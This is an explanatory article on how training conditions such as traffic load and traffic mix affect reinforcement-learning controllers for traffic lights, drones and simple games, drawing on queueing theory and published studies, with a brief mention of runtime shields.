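# Training conditions and runtime shields in machine-learned controllers

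## Learned controllers, traffic load and training conditions

A learned controller is a program that operates a technical system, called the plant, by rules learned in training instead of rules written by an engineer. Researchers have built learned controllers for traffic lights, hospital admissions and data centres, and Walton and Xu (2021), in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues*, trace the idea back at least to a 1996 study by Crites and Barto on dispatching lifts in a building. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the program tries commands, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the commands that earned more of it. This takes a great deal of trial and error, so designers mostly train controllers in a simulator.

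Developers choose the traffic a controller trains on in simulation, but the traffic it later handles may be heavier or come from other roads. The choice of training conditions affects how well the controller performs in use, and training on the closest copy of the expected traffic does not always produce the best controller for that traffic.

A runtime shield is a small program between a controller and the plant it controls. It reads each command and a simplified description of the plant's state, then either passes the command on or replaces it. Designers compute the shield separately from the controller's training, using a model of the plant, and can build it to enforce a safety rule or to improve a performance score.

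### A junction as a decision problem

In a simple example, a crossroads has four approaches and a light with two settings, green for north-south (NS) or green for east-west (EW). The plant is the junction with its queues. Its state is the information the next step depends on, here the number of cars waiting on each approach, such as (4, 1, 2, 0) for north, east, south and west. At every time step the controller reads the state and issues a command, NS or EW. If a green light lets one car through from each of its two approaches, the queues after NS are (3, 1, 1, 0). New cars then arrive at random, at most one per approach, so sixteen states can follow. The policy is the rule that links states to commands. The reward might be minus the number of waiting cars. Control engineers often flip the sign and minimize the result, which they call a cost.

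The mathematical name for this set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of commands A, and a probability rule p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the chance that command a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. "Markov" means that the rule needs only the present state and command, and the route by which the plant got there makes no difference. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of issuing command a in state s. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

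G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

For systems that run continuously, such as a traffic junction, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) use the long-run average cost in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*. They call a policy stable if that average stays finite, which at a junction means that the queues do not grow forever. In their experiments on queueing networks and traffic signals, RL programs that learned while operating by directly minimising queue length often failed to meet even this requirement.

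The rule p combines the plant's response to a command with the arrival of new work from outside. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) separates the two. In its model, the next state depends on the current state, the command and an outside input z, which follows its own probability rule that the controller cannot influence. At the junction, z is the stream of arriving cars, so a designer who changes the training traffic changes only the rule for z.

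*Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes the same split and shows that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP over the plant's own states if the inputs at different times are independent and follow the same distribution. Road traffic rarely meets this condition. A busy minute at half past seven suggests that more will follow, and a controller that reads only queue lengths cannot tell a chance burst from the start of the rush hour. Mao and colleagues class this as a partially observed problem. The best policy for such a controller depends on how often each kind of burst occurred in training, so the training traffic affects the policy even when nobody intends it to.

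### What "training distribution" can mean

Writers use "training distribution" for three different things. One is the set of outside conditions that the designer controls: arrival rates, the mix of traffic, and the number of cars queued when a simulation starts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises these conditions as "contexts", each of which fixes one variant of the environment. Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another. Each set has its own probabilities, and in some versions of the problem the learning algorithm may adjust the training probabilities as it learns. Used without qualification, "training distribution" means the outside conditions during training, and "test distribution" means those in which the finished controller runs.

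"Training conditions" can also refer to the dynamics of the simulated system, such as how many cars clear in one green phase or how quickly drivers pull away. Walton and Xu warn that a road simulator may leave out lane changes, or drivers who accelerate through an amber light. A controller can therefore train on the correct arrival rates but in a simulation that doesn't match the real junction.

Then there are the states that the controller actually visits. Mao and colleagues write the discounted visiting frequency of a state s under policy π as

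ρ_π(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

Designers don't set this quantity directly. It depends on the arrivals, the dynamics and the policy, so it changes as the policy does. A poor policy early in training produces long queues in the simulator, while a good one later produces hardly any. Two designers with identical traffic settings could therefore give their neural networks quite different experience. In a large class of stable queueing systems, a large backlog is improbable, so *RL-QN* (2020), a learning method for queueing networks, learns only for states below a threshold and uses a simple baseline rule above it. A learned policy without such a fallback has very few samples to rely on when queues get long.

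The most systematic attempt to sort all this out is recent. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into five components and define a shift as a change in at least one of them. At the junction they would look like this:

| Component that changes | Example at the junction |
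|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | The day starts with queues already in place |
| Observation mechanism | A roadside detector begins to miss cars |
| Policy implementation | Engineers compress the network to fit cheaper hardware, and some commands change |
| Transition dynamics | More cars arrive, or a wet road slows them down |
| Reward mechanism | The city starts to count a waiting bus as ten cars |

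Wibowo and colleagues separately record whether the change happens between training and deployment, during operation, or both. They treat differences in the visited states as a result of a change in one of the five components or of further learning, not as a type of shift.

The taxonomy is a little coarse for traffic. If the state consists of queue lengths, a higher arrival rate and a slippery road both count as changes in transition dynamics, because both alter the probabilities of the next state. Mao and colleagues' model has a separate rule for outside inputs, which distinguishes the two. This distinction is useful because a designer can usually vary arrivals in a simulator but may not know how to simulate the road properly.

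The taxonomy usefully limits the claims that a test can support. Wibowo and colleagues re-examine published results for a simulated running robot trained without noise. Random noise in its observations cut its score by 84 per cent, and noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it by 34 per cent, though the researchers caution that equal noise settings need not be equally severe. In their own grid-world tests, one standard learning algorithm recovered better from moving obstacles than from any other change, but that same change hurt another algorithm most. Coping with unfamiliar traffic is therefore no evidence that a controller can cope with faulty detectors.

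### Why load is a special condition

Load is the amount of arriving work relative to what the plant can handle. Unlike many other conditions, load does not have a roughly proportional effect, as can be seen in the simplest model of a queue, the M/M/1 queue. Customers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server deals with them one at a time at an average rate μ. The load is ρ = λ/μ. (This ρ is unrelated to the visiting frequency above.) As long as ρ is below 1, the average number of customers in the system is ρ/(1 − ρ), and the probability that there are at least n is ρⁿ.

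| Load ρ | Average number in system | Average time in system, in service times | Share of time with 10 or more | Share of time with 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.1% | about one in a million |
| 0.80 | 4 | 5 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 10 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 20 | 60% | 36% |

When load rises from 0.80 to 0.95, arrivals increase by less than a fifth, but the average number of customers in the system almost quintuples. The system holds twenty or more customers about 1 per cent of the time at the lower load and more than a third of the time at the higher one. At a load of 1 or above, there is no long-run average because the queue keeps growing. A modest error in the designer's traffic forecast can therefore put the controller in states that it rarely visited in training.

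Unlike in this model, the capacity of a real junction depends partly on the controller's decisions, because a green light for an empty road wastes service. Suppose a policy wastes one service opportunity in ten. At a load of 0.50, the effective load becomes 0.56 and the average number in the system rises from 1 to 1.25. At 0.85, the same fault triples the average, from 5.7 to 17. At 0.90, the effective load reaches 1 and the queue grows without limit. Training in light traffic would therefore barely penalise this fault, even though it causes severe congestion in heavy traffic.

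Pavse and colleagues describe how this problem gets worse during learning. Bad commands lengthen the queues, which puts the network in states it has no data for. Its estimates there are poor, so it issues more bad commands. In their example, a network has to extrapolate from queue lengths of 10 to queue lengths of 10,000. Walton and Xu similarly note that training on small queues in a simulator may give a poor controller at higher load, which is often the case the designer cares about most. But raising the simulated load leaves fewer independent episodes of congestion to learn from in a training run of a given length, because busy queues take a long time to empty.

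Load is also distinct from composition, which is how traffic is divided among the roads. If a car arrives on each approach to the junction with probability 0.4 per step, each direction needs green for at least 40 per cent of the time, and the load is 0.8. If the probability is instead 0.6 on the north and south approaches and 0.2 on the east and west, the total traffic and the load stay the same, but north-south needs at least 60 per cent of the green time. A policy that splits the green equally was adequate in the first case, but in the second it lets the north-south queues grow without end. Composition can also change the load. With probabilities of 0.6 from the north, 0.2 from the south and 0.4 from each side, the total traffic is still the same, but the load rises to 1 because the two directions together need all of the green time, and no policy can keep the average queue finite.

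Sensitivity to traffic is not inevitable, because a controller can sometimes use a good measurement of the present state instead of a good forecast. Walton and Xu discuss a classical rule, MaxWeight, that always serves the permitted combination of queues with the largest total backlog. It keeps the queues stable whenever any policy could, without using the arrival rates. Stability is a weaker aim than short waiting times, though, and short waiting times are the reason for training a controller. Walton and Xu also recall that AT&T used to re-optimise its telephone routing periodically from estimated traffic, and that a scheme based only on which local lines were blocked at the moment worked much better.

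### Measuring how much the training choice matters

Let Perf(r,k) be the cost, for instance the total waiting time, of a controller that trained in condition r and runs in condition k. Lower is better. Training is matched when r and k are the same and mismatched when they differ. The spread for a test condition k is the gap between the worst and the best controller in that condition:

spread(k) = max over r of Perf(r,k) − min over r of Perf(r,k).

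A small table with invented figures shows how to read it.

| | Runs in light traffic | Runs in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in light traffic | 10 | 60 |
| Trained in heavy traffic | 12 | 40 |

The spread is 2 in light traffic and 20 in heavy traffic, so the training choice matters much more in heavy traffic here. The matched controller performs better in both columns. Mismatched training gives the better controller exactly when Perf(r,k) is lower than Perf(k,k). That would have happened in light traffic if the controller trained in heavy traffic had scored 9 instead of 12.

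Controllers have to be compared within a column, where the test load is the same. The zero-shot survey describes another common measure, the generalisation gap, which compares a controller's test performance with its own training performance. This gap can mislead when the condition is traffic load, because light traffic is easier. The controller trained in heavy traffic has a cost of 40 in training and 12 in light traffic, so it appears to generalise very well, although it is the worse of the two controllers in light traffic.

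The spread has two weaknesses. It depends only on the best and worst controllers, so adding training conditions can widen it but never narrow it. It also includes chance differences between training runs. Mao and colleagues trained a program to send jobs to one of two equally fast servers, where the best policy is to choose the shorter queue. A standard algorithm struggled to learn this policy because a random burst of large jobs affected the reward far more than the choice of server did. When they corrected for the particular sequence of arrivals, the variance of the learning signal fell by a factor of 50 and the test reward rose by 33 per cent. Two training runs in identical traffic can evidently end in different policies, so a spread computed from one controller per condition would be above zero even if the conditions made no difference.

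If performance varies less across training conditions when a shield is added, it has become less dependent on training. Separate evidence is needed to show that the shield guarantees some safety rule regardless of how the controller was trained.

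## How performance changes when traffic differs from training

A controller usually does worse in traffic it did not train on, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to two thirds more travel time. The direct measure of the loss is Perf(r,k) − Perf(k,k), which is how much worse a controller performs in condition k if it trained in condition r instead of k. To calculate it, researchers have to train a second controller on the test traffic. Many instead compare the learned controller with conventional signals, which shows whether it is still worth using but not how much worse the mismatch made it.

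The evidence is also fairly limited. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) notes that work on robust RL for traffic signals has focused much more on noisy sensors and disturbed states than on changes in demand.

### Cars from other directions

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, simulated a junction between a main road and a smaller cross street and varied the origin-destination pattern, the number of cars per hour going from each approach to each exit. They trained one controller on pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C, then tested both on three new patterns, D, E and F. They compared both with actuated control, the usual method in practice, in which detectors extend or end a green light by fixed rules. They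 re-optimised the actuated controller's timings for every test pattern.

The study's headline result is that, on the familiar traffic of pattern A, both learned controllers cut the average delay of every movement through the junction by 11 to 32 per cent. Kwesiga and colleagues measured how much the new patterns differed from A with an index borrowed from image comparison, which is 0 for identical patterns and at most 1. On pattern E, which scored 0.216, the single-pattern controller still beat actuated control on most movements. On pattern D, which scored 0.603, it delayed eastbound cars longer than actuated control did, whether they were turning left or going straight on. The three-pattern controller beat actuated control on most movements in D and did slightly worse on two left turns that carried only 60 cars an hour each. On pattern F, which scored 0.455, the three-pattern controller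 did much better than the single-pattern one on the busier movements.

The extra patterns may have helped by bringing the training traffic closer to the test traffic. D is 0.603 from A but only 0.349 from B. For E, the closest added pattern was hardly closer than A (0.205 against 0.216), and the two controllers performed about equally there. Three test patterns are too few to separate this explanation from a benefit of variety itself. The added variety did little harm on pattern A, where the three-pattern controller lost about five or six percentage points of its advantage on two left turns and roughly kept it elsewhere. However, it needed about 1,250 simulated hours to settle instead of 500.

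The study cannot show how a controller trained on D would have performed in D. The single-pattern controller failed there relative to actuated control, and the full performance loss from the mismatch between training and traffic could be larger.

### Distance as a predictor of the loss

If dissimilar traffic does more harm, a designer might hope to predict the loss from a single number. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, tried this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let P(i) be the share of all cars that make movement i, such as a left turn from the north. The divergence is

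D(P_train | P_test) = Σᵢ P_train(i) ln [P_train(i) / P_test(i)].

If training traffic splits evenly between north-south and east-west and test traffic splits 60:40, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. If the test traffic splits 80:20 instead, the divergence is 0.22. Training at 80:20 and testing at an even split gives 0.19, so the measure is not symmetric. It also depends only on shares, so the divergence is zero if twice as many cars arrive in the same proportions.

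Taschin and colleagues applied the measure to MetaLight, a 2020 system designed to cope with new traffic. MetaLight trains a neural network on many scenarios so that a few more learning steps should adapt it to a new one. Adapting it took about two minutes, compared with two hours to train a controller from scratch. At one simulated junction, the researchers compared MetaLight with a controller trained specifically for each test scenario and with an ordinary controller trained for one scenario and not adapted. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

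| Test scenario | Cars per hour | Trained for this scenario | MetaLight, adapted | Ordinary controller, unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,313 | 79 | 97 | 85 |
| 2 | 1,344 | 85 | 96 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,314 | 96 | 101 | 106 |
| 4 | 1,758 | 110 | 116 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,691 | 147 | 153 | 245 |

MetaLight's travel times were 4 to 22 per cent longer than those of the specialised controllers. The worst case was scenario 1, whose divergence from the average training traffic was 0.21. Taschin and colleagues conclude that losses clearly rise with divergence for both MetaLight and the unadapted controller.

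Scenarios 3 and 5 in the table are a large exception. Their mixes of movements are almost the same, with a divergence of only about 0.002, so any training mix is about equally far from both. Yet the unadapted controller lost 10 per cent in scenario 3 and 66 per cent in scenario 5, which carries 29 per cent more cars. Scenarios 2 and 4 are also similar, with a divergence of about 0.004, and the unadapted controller lost nothing in the lighter traffic and 12 per cent in the heavier. The measure divides out total volume, which caused most of the loss in these cases.

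The paper is inconsistent about two details. According to the text, the unadapted controller was trained for scenario 1, but the results fit scenario 2 better. The caption of the volume table describes training traffic, while the text describes test traffic, and the totals suggest the text is right. The divergence still fails as a predictor in either case, because scenarios 1 and 2 both have light traffic and scenario 5 has heavy traffic.

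Taschin and colleagues also used recorded traffic from a junction in Orem, Utah, training controllers on the morning or the midday hour and running them in the other hours. Without adaptation, the morning controller was 17 per cent slower than the comparison controller in the evening peak, and the midday controller was 18 per cent slower in the morning. The KL divergences calculated from hourly volumes were 0.21 and 0.20 for these two cases. In the other two cases, with divergences of 0.16 and 0.08, the unadapted controllers did better than the comparison controllers. This pattern supports the KL measure, and one of the two better results came in an evening peak with 53 per cent more cars than the midday training hour. But the comparison controller for midday traffic averaged 82 seconds in one experiment and 62 in the other, a difference larger than any of these effects, so the four results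 are weak evidence.

### Heavier and lighter traffic

Equal increases and decreases in traffic can do very different amounts of harm. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, tested both in a simulation of a junction in Kuwait, using hourly counts from sensors under the road. The controller chose the length of each green light. Alsaqabi trained it on weekday traffic, then ran it in weekday traffic with 15 per cent fewer or more cars and in Kuwaiti weekend traffic. The table shows average delay in seconds per car.

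| Test traffic | Learned controller | Actuated control | Reduction in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 27.22 | 41.52 | 34% |
| Weekday, 15% fewer cars | 26.31 | 35.75 | 26% |
| Weekday, 15% more cars | 29.43 | 46.78 | 37% |
| Friday | 25.94 | 34.67 | 25% |
| Saturday | 26.61 | 40.19 | 34% |

Fifteen per cent more traffic added 2.2 seconds to the learned controller's delay, while fifteen per cent less cut it by only 0.9 seconds. The KL divergence is zero in both cases. Alsaqabi presents the weekend figures as evidence that the controller generalises, and it did keep a clear lead over actuated control. Delays were shorter than on weekdays, but weekend traffic at this junction is lighter, with lower peaks, so they would fall under almost any controller. The lead over actuated control shrank from 34 to 25 per cent on Friday, which could mean that the weekday policy suited Friday less well,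 or only that quiet roads leave less delay to remove. Alsaqabi did not train a controller on weekend traffic, which would have settled the question.

The same problem affects claims about heavy traffic. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) trained several controllers without demand surges and then doubled the number of cars. Travel time rose to about 12 times its normal value under one established learned controller. It rose by about as much under fixed-time signals, which follow a preset plan and involve no training, and more than twentyfold under a simple rule that reacts to the number of moving and stopped cars. Most of the learned controller's increase therefore evidently came from the harder task rather than from a failure to generalise. The increase also depends on the road network. In another of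 their tests, a surge hurt the same kind of learned controller more in a network of 30 junctions than in one of three, although the two had started out similarly congested.

An earlier study, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019), did include controllers trained on the surge itself. It used morning traffic from a real junction and simulated the end of a concert or match by multiplying the cars from the north by 2.5 for two hours. A controller trained with this surge had an average travel time of 306 seconds, compared with 202 for one trained and tested on ordinary traffic, so the surge added about 100 seconds even with matched training. A controller trained without the surge averaged significantly longer than 306 seconds, and its results varied widely from run to run, with some extremely long travel times. In a separate test,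 a simulated accident that blocked part of one approach almost tripled travel time in the worst cases. This is a different kind of mismatch, because the accident changed how the road worked and not only how many cars arrived.

Rodrigues and Azevedo also found that a controller with 40 episodes of ordinary training adapted to the surge within a couple of further episodes. With 30 per cent less traffic, even a controller trained for the lighter load was barely better than actuated control (168 against 171 seconds), so training conditions mattered little.

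However, harm does not necessarily keep growing with load. Kwesiga and colleagues deliberately kept traffic between 0.5 and 1.05 times the junction's capacity. Below that range, minimum green times determine most of the signal plan. When demand is well above capacity, most green lights run to their maximum length, and learned and actuated control both behave much like fixed-time signals. The training choice should therefore matter most at a junction that is busy but can still handle its traffic under good control.

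### How unfamiliar traffic produces bad commands

A controller can perform badly even in a state that was familiar from training. Suppose three cars are waiting on the east-west road and the controller keeps their light red for five more steps. In training, one car arrived there every ten steps on average, so the queue would typically have grown to 3.5. In the test traffic, eight arrive every ten steps, so the queue grows to 7. The controller observes the same three cars in both cases and issues the same command, but in the test traffic that command leaves twice as many cars waiting. Taschin and colleagues call this concept shift, meaning that the same observation leads to a different outcome. They use the term covariate shift when the observations themselves fall outside the training data.

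Many learned controllers choose commands through a value estimate Q(s,a), a prediction of the total future reward after command a in state s. Training repeatedly moves the estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′),

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best command in the next state. The target thus contains another estimate. If training never reached queues of 40 cars, the network still produces a number for them, but no experience has corrected it. The controller then picks the command with the highest predicted value, and an error of a few per cent is enough to put the wrong command on top.

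Each value estimate is calculated from the estimate for the next state, so information about new rewards reaches earlier states only one learning step at a time. Taschin and colleagues suspect that MetaLight adapts poorly to scenarios far from its training because a few learning steps are too few to update a long chain of states. In their experiments, more steps helped at first, but travel times began to rise again after three. They take this as partial support for their explanation. It is only partial because the explanation does not account for the rise after three steps.

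The format of the inputs matters too, especially for aircraft and drones, where the number of neighbours varies. The simplest neural networks need a fixed number of inputs, so some designers give each aircraft only the positions of its N nearest neighbours. If N is five and training never involves more than six aircraft, every aircraft sees all the others. With 25 in the air, each cannot see 19 of the others. Mollinga and van Hoof (2020), in *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, point out that a small movement can also change which neighbour is nearest and so reshuffle the inputs, even though the airspace has hardly changed.

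Mollinga and van Hoof instead used networks that accept any number of aircraft. They trained the networks with at most 10 aircraft in the simulated airspace, then tested them in normal traffic, with up to 25, and in traffic 50 per cent denser, with up to 35. One design averages the information from all neighbours. It resolved 85.6 per cent of potential conflicts in normal traffic and 82.9 per cent in the denser traffic, and the median number of crashes in a simulated day rose from five to eight. The other design learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It resolved 89.8 per cent in normal traffic and 88.1 per cent in the denser traffic, and the median number of crashes rose from zero to one. Mollinga and van Hoof suggest that averaging over many aircraft obscures the information about the one that matters. Conflicts occurred when the airspace was unusually full, which they attribute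 to the low numbers in training. However, they did not train a controller on dense traffic for comparison, and dense traffic is harder anyway. The drop in performance is also small for a peak three and a half times the training maximum, so a suitable input format seems to prevent much of the harm.

Pavse and colleagues described a feedback loop in controllers that are still learning, in which poor commands lengthen the queues and unfamiliar queues lead to more poor commands. The same loop can trap a controller that has finished training, whose policy stays the same however unfamiliar the queues become.

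The harm done by traffic outside the training range depends heavily on load. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller trained on queues of up to ten cars wastes 2 per cent of a junction's capacity within that range and 15 per cent when the queue is longer. At a load of 0.80, a queue pushed past ten by a random burst will shrink again, because the junction can still clear 0.85 cars in the time that 0.80 arrive. At a load of 0.90, the same burst leaves the junction clearing 0.85 cars while 0.90 arrive, so the queue grows by one car every twenty service times on average and moves further outside the training range. If the controller still wasted only 2 per cent, the junction could clear 0.98 cars in that time and the queue would shrink.

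This also helps explain why the two directions differ. A controller trained in heavy traffic also sees short queues, at the start of each simulation and between bursts, so its training covers much of what happens in light traffic. A controller trained in light traffic misses most of what happens in heavy traffic. For example, an M/M/1 queue with a load of 0.95 holds fewer than ten customers about 40 per cent of the time, while one with a load of 0.50 hardly ever reaches ten.

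Such a loop would produce erratic results like those of Rodrigues and Azevedo's unprepared controller, since chance would determine which runs entered it. But they did not track the states that the controller visited, so the loop is only inferred from the travel times. Alsaqabi's controller, which lost little with 15 per cent more traffic, had less scope for error because the order of the lights was fixed and every green had to last between 15 and 60 seconds. Whatever the network had learned, no single command could keep an approach at red for long.

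## Cases in which training on other conditions gave the better controller

Controllers usually perform worse when their training conditions differ from the test conditions, but three studies report experiments in which such controllers did better. One study varied the mix of cars at road junctions, another the number of drones in the air, and the third the amount of random noise in simple video games. The better drone controller was trained in harder conditions than those of the test, while the better game players were trained in easier ones, so harder training does not explain all the cases. The studies differ greatly in how well they rule out luck.

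### Traffic lights and the share of through traffic

A 2019 traffic-light experiment used a simulated city with one main east-west road and two junctions where smaller farm roads meet it. The researchers called cars that only cross the city on the main road, in either direction, "bulk traffic". They trained Controller-r on traffic in which bulk traffic made up a share r of all cars, with r set to 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90. They then tested each controller at all six shares, so the training and test shares differed in most tests.

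Each controller ran both junctions at once. Its 16 inputs were the number of cars on each of the four approaches to each junction and the time those cars had spent waiting. It chose one of four commands, since each of the two lights could be green for north-south or for east-west. The neural network had two hidden layers, with 604 and 1,166 units, and learned value estimates of the kind described above, with a discount factor of 0.95. Training consisted of 100 rounds and took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. In each round, cars arrived for 1,500 simulated seconds, and the simulation then ran for another 2,000 seconds with no new arrivals. The training reward combined the number of waiting cars with their waiting time, but the researchers compared the finished controllers by total waiting time alone, which is their Perf(r,k).

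Without a shield, Controller-0.9 had a lower total waiting time than Controller-0.65 at every share tested, including 0.65. The researchers conclude that a designer who expects a share of 0.65 would do better to train at 0.9. The spread across all six controllers was large without a shield and much smaller with one.

Raising r changes the mix of traffic, so it doesn't simply make training harder. Suppose 1,000 cars arrive per hour. When r is 0.65, 650 of them drive straight through on the main road and 350 use a farm road. When r is 0.9, 900 drive straight through and 100 use a farm road, so the main road needs more green time and the farm roads need less. The load may also rise a little, because a through car crosses both junctions while a car that stays on a farm road crosses only one. If every farm-road car did that, the number of crossings would rise from 1,650 to 1,900, or by 15 per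 cent. With other routes it would rise by less. Controller-0.9 trained on fewer than a third as many farm-road cars as Controller-0.65, yet it did better in the traffic where those cars were most common. Its advantage therefore can't have come from extra practice with the difficult part of the test.

The researchers do not explain the result, but present it as an example of how unexpectedly machine learning can behave. The pattern of results gives a small clue to the cause. If each controller had learned something specific to its own mix of traffic, Controller-0.65 should have had its best chance of winning at 0.65. A controller that wins at every mix may simply be better overall, perhaps because of its training traffic or because its training run happened to go well.

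In the same city, a controller whose training lacked variety managed the traffic well for about half the simulation, then held the main road's light at red. The number of waiting cars rose steeply and traffic in the city froze. There is no evidence that Controller-0.65 had this fault. But a milder version of it would raise a controller's waiting time at many traffic shares at once, and a comparison with another controller would then mostly measure the fault.

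### Drones trained in extremely dense traffic

In *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) predicted at the outset that heavier training traffic would help, which makes a chance finding less likely. They simulated drones that cruise in 16 stacked layers, each 50 feet high. Each layer allows only a 45-degree range of headings, so drones in the same layer fly in roughly the same direction. A drone that needs a new heading has to climb or descend through the traffic in other layers.

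About one drone in twenty received an order to change altitude. The learned controller steered only these drones, changing their vertical speed, horizontal speed and heading. The others flew straight on at 10 metres per second. An intrusion occurs when two drones in the same layer come within 50 metres of each other, and a conflict is a predicted intrusion. The controller's only reward was a penalty of 0.25 per intrusion at each time step. Its inputs always described the drone itself and the three most urgent neighbours, so their format did not change in heavier traffic, whereas it can in the aircraft controllers discussed above.

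In the first experiment, Groot and colleagues trained a separate controller for each of six traffic densities and tested each one at the density it was trained on. They compared the controllers with the "shortest way out" rule, an analytical method that calculates the smallest change in velocity that avoids a predicted intrusion. The table gives intrusions per 1,000 altitude changes.

| Drones per square nautical mile | Drones in the air | Shortest-way-out rule | Matched learned controller | Difference |
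|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 206 | 2.6 | 5.0 | +88% |
| 50 | 412 | 2.8 | 5.2 | +86% |
| 100 | 824 | 7.7 | 6.4 | −17% |
| 150 | 1,237 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 1,649 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12% |
| 300 | 2,473 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −30% |

Groot and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers improve relative to the rule as traffic gets denser, although the figure for 200 does not fit the trend. Surprisingly, at the two lightest densities the learned controllers caused almost twice as many intrusions as the simple geometric rule, even though the task was easy and they had trained on exactly the right traffic.

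In the second experiment, the researchers trained controllers at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000 and tested all three at the six densities in the table. A density of 2,000 would put about 16,500 drones in the simulated airspace, nearly seven times the heaviest test traffic. The controller trained at 25 did badly in dense traffic. The controllers trained at 300 and 2,000 performed about equally up to a density of 150, and above that the one trained at 2,000 had fewer intrusions. It also had fewer intrusions than the matched controllers at nearly every density.

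The controller trained in dense traffic lost its advantage over the shortest-way-out rule in light traffic. At densities of 25 and 50, the two had roughly the same number of intrusions, about half as many as the matched controllers. The controller's intrusions were also more severe there than in denser traffic, meaning that the other drone came further inside the 50-metre limit. Groot and colleagues suspect that a controller trained in dense traffic may have a minimum density below which it should not operate.

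They attribute the advantage of dense training to the rarity of useful experience at low densities. Their figures imply that, if the drones are spread evenly over the layers, a random point in a layer has a drone within 50 metres about 0.4 per cent of the time at a density of 25, about 4 per cent at 300 and about 25 per cent at 2,000. A controller training at 25 therefore gets a reward of zero at nearly every step, and most of its data contain nothing about how to avoid an intrusion.

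Groot and colleagues add that variety matters as well as quantity. In dense traffic, a drone is often in conflict with several others at once. The controllers trained at 300 and 2,000 differed only in test traffic above 150, where such conflicts become more likely, so the researchers infer that the extra practice with these conflicts caused the difference.

The controller trained at 25 also kept a higher horizontal speed than the others and took longer to change altitude in dense traffic. Groot and colleagues think it had learned to loiter until a gap appeared, which works when the layers are nearly empty. Controllers trained in denser traffic flew more cautiously and got into fewer conflicts, even though the reward did not depend on conflicts. This fits the explanation, since a new conflict is more dangerous in dense traffic, but it does not independently confirm it, because all these measurements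 come from the same three controllers.

The cruising drones never reacted to other drones, so the study provides little evidence about traffic in which every drone tries to avoid the others. The simulated traffic was also spread evenly, while Groot and colleagues expect real traffic to have crowded spots.

### Games learned without noise

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that a program may learn a noisy game better if it trains without the noise. The name comes from tennis, where a player may master the strokes more easily indoors than in wind and then play better outdoors.

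Bono and colleagues rebuilt three Atari games, Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, on small grids. This let them list every reachable state and calculate pᵢⱼ, the probability that a given command leads from state i to state j. They then added noise with the formula

p′ᵢⱼ = (|S| pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (|S| + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ),

where |S| is the number of states and each δᵢⱼ is a random number from a normal distribution around zero. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The standard deviation of δ was 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise, and the researchers drew new values before each game. With noise, a Pac-Man ghost can suddenly jump to a square that it could not normally reach. If negative values of δ count as zero, low noise sends about 4 per cent of moves to a state that the ordinary rules exclude, and high noise about 17 per cent.

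For each noisy game, the study compares agents trained with that level of noise and agents trained without noise. Every agent trained for 1,000 games and played ten noisy test games after every ten training games. Some agents used Q-learning, described earlier, and others used SARSA, a variant that updates value estimates using the command the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. Each result is an average over 500 agents.

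On most of the Pac-Man boards plotted in the paper, agents trained without noise scored higher than those trained with it, at both noise levels. In Pong and Breakout they did as well or better. The researchers found a similar result with a more natural change to the game. When tested against teleporting ghosts, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better than agents trained against teleporting ones. The researchers also report the effect in Pong with two kinds of opposing paddle, one that follows the ball and one that moves at random, but the paper's text and captions differ on which was used for training.

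It is unclear how common the effect is. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* reports that it occurred consistently across games and variations, but the paper mentions "several cases" among 60 game variants and gives no overall count. Eight of those variants, one for each game board, cannot test the effect because they have no added noise or other change. On one Pac-Man board with randomly moving ghosts, the agents trained without noise did worse. In the 2024 version of the paper, they did better on the same board with SARSA, so the result may depend on the learning method or the noise level as well as on the game.

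Most of these agents stored their value estimates in a table with one entry for each state and command, but the traffic-light and drone controllers used neural networks. In the appendix to the 2024 version, Bono and colleagues report consistent results for 50 agents, each trained for 10,000 games with DQN, a standard neural-network method. The paper still lists the extension to neural networks as an open question.

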